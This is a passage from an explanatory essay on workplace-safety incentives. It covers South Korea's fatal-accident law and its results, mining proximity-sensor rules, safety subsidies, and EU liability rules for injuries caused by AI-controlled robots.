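| The full VSL of $10 million | $10,000 |

None of the first three would change the decision. Prison might, because executives would serve the sentence themselves and could buy a machine to avoid it, even if the machine lost the company money. So far few have gone to prison. Korea Pro's *South Korea’s industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026) covers convictions that became final in the first half of 2026, for accidents that killed 38 workers. Of the 39 executives and managers convicted, one went straight to prison and 36 received suspended sentences.

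Deaths in the first nine months of the year fell from 510 in 2022 to 457 in 2025, then to 366 in 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026). Officials credit the latest drop to stricter inspections and workplace safety efforts. But the death rate was falling long before the Act, from 15.6 per 100,000 insured workers in 2000 to 4.3 in 2021, according to Kang's *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (2022). The 10 percent fall in deaths between 2022 and 2025 is not a clear break from that trend.

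Nobody can firmly credit the Act with the fall in construction deaths, because building starts also fell, by about 24 percent in 2023 and another 6 percent in 2024. Bizhankook reports that most analysts think this slump contributed to the fall in deaths. In manufacturing, deaths rose 10.9 percent to 132 in the first nine months of 2026, but they would have been almost unchanged without a factory fire that killed 14 people.

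Firms can also respond with paperwork. The Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* reports that people at building sites say they are preparing documents to protect the boss. Outsourcing protects firms less than it used to, because a company that controls a site can also be liable for its contractors' workers. Ha found that large manufacturers used fewer contract workers after an earlier law made the manufacturers responsible for those workers' safety.

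In October 2026 parliament passed a further penalty, of up to 5 percent of operating profit, for companies whose safety violations kill three or more workers within a year. 김 (2026), in *'영업익 5% 과징금' 산안법 본회의 통과⋯반복 산재엔 '등록 말소'*, reports that the opposition warned of bankruptcies and lost jobs, while a supporter replied that very few companies have three such deaths in a year. The supporter is right, but the law's main weakness is that it applies to so few companies. If each of a firm's 50 workers has a 50 in 100,000 risk of dying at work each year, the chance of three separate fatal accidents in a year is about 1 in 400,000. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees had 223 of the 366 deaths in 2026, and most of these businesses will never face the penalty.

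The same law lets subcontracted workers ask the main company to stop dangerous work, and it provides rewards for people who report violations. These measures may do more for workers at small firms, if those workers can use them without losing their jobs.

### Bans, required sensors and subsidies

A ban on sending people into a dangerous place takes the worker out of the cost comparison. The employer has to use a machine, leave the work undone or break the law. In India, contractors often break the rules on sewer cleaning when they expect no punishment. A ban works best where inspectors can easily see who goes in and a suitable machine is available.

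Requiring safer equipment leaves people in the job but lowers their risk. In underground coal mines, remote control moved the operators of continuous mining machines out of the driver's seat, but many then stood beside the machine in a narrow tunnel, where it could pin them against the wall. Between 1984 and 2014, about 35 American miners died after being crushed or struck by these machines. A 2015 federal rule therefore required mines to fit the machines with proximity detection. The machine generates a magnetic field, the miner wears a device that senses it, and the machine stops if the miner gets too close.

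This adds to the machine's cost, *c*, and lowers the remaining risk, *q*. Mines can't avoid the rule by hiring a contractor, because it applies to the machine. They could still use scoops and coal haulers without the sensors, since a similar rule proposed for those vehicles later in 2015 stalled. Other electrical equipment can interfere with the signal, and a miner may forget the device. The number of lives the rule has saved is also hard to measure. There was about one such death a year before the rule, and there have been fewer coal miners since, so several years without a death could be luck.

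Subsidies lower *c* and give employers no new reason to hide injuries or outsource the work. An evaluation of Ohio's safety grants at 468 employers found that compensation claims by affected workers fell by 66 percent after the grant-funded equipment arrived. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, because firms tend to apply after an unusually bad year. Subsidies can also pay for machines that employers would have bought without help.

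### When an AI-controlled machine injures someone

In the European Union, a worker hurt by a robot usually claims first from the national accident insurance system. German law bars most lawsuits against the employer, as American law does. French workers can get extra compensation if they prove that the employer ignored a danger it should have known about. Rules on machines and defective products determine what the robot's maker has to do and what it pays.

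The new Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to apply from January 20, 2027. Until then, makers follow a 2006 directive that has no specific rules for machine learning. *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft regulation, which required an independent body to test AI that performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot when someone approaches. The final version keeps this requirement for safety systems whose behavior evolves through machine learning, but does not require outside testing for every robot that uses AI. A maker can avoid the extra test by using AI to plan the robot's movements and a conventional sensor to trigger the emergency stop, which is probably also safer.

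Liability for defects changes sooner, because a revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Older machines stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive treats software as a product, so the developer of a robot's AI can be liable as well as the robot's manufacturer. Injured people do not have to prove negligence, but they still have to show a defect, harm and a link between them. A court can presume the defect if the maker withholds evidence, or if a defect is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

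Who pays then depends on what went wrong:

- If the maker's own software update causes the robot to misjudge a person's position, the maker is liable even though the robot was safe when sold.
- If another company substantially modifies the robot without the maker's control, for example by retraining it for a new task, that company takes on the maker's liability for the modified part.
- If the employer switches off a sound safety sensor, the machine may not be defective at all. Accident insurance pays the worker, and the employer may face a fine or have to reimburse the insurer.

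If a defect and the employer's carelessness both contributed to an injury, the worker can claim full damages from the maker. The maker may then try to recover part of this from the employer, but national law may protect the employer from such claims. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue for negligence involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025, so those cases still depend on each country's law.

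Becker and colleagues explain that German courts look favorably on makers that follow recognized technical standards. But in 2021 the main international standard for safety software did not yet cover systems that learn. Until standards for these systems are settled, a maker cannot be sure how much testing a court will consider enough. It may charge more, or sell only to factories that keep people fenced off from the robots.
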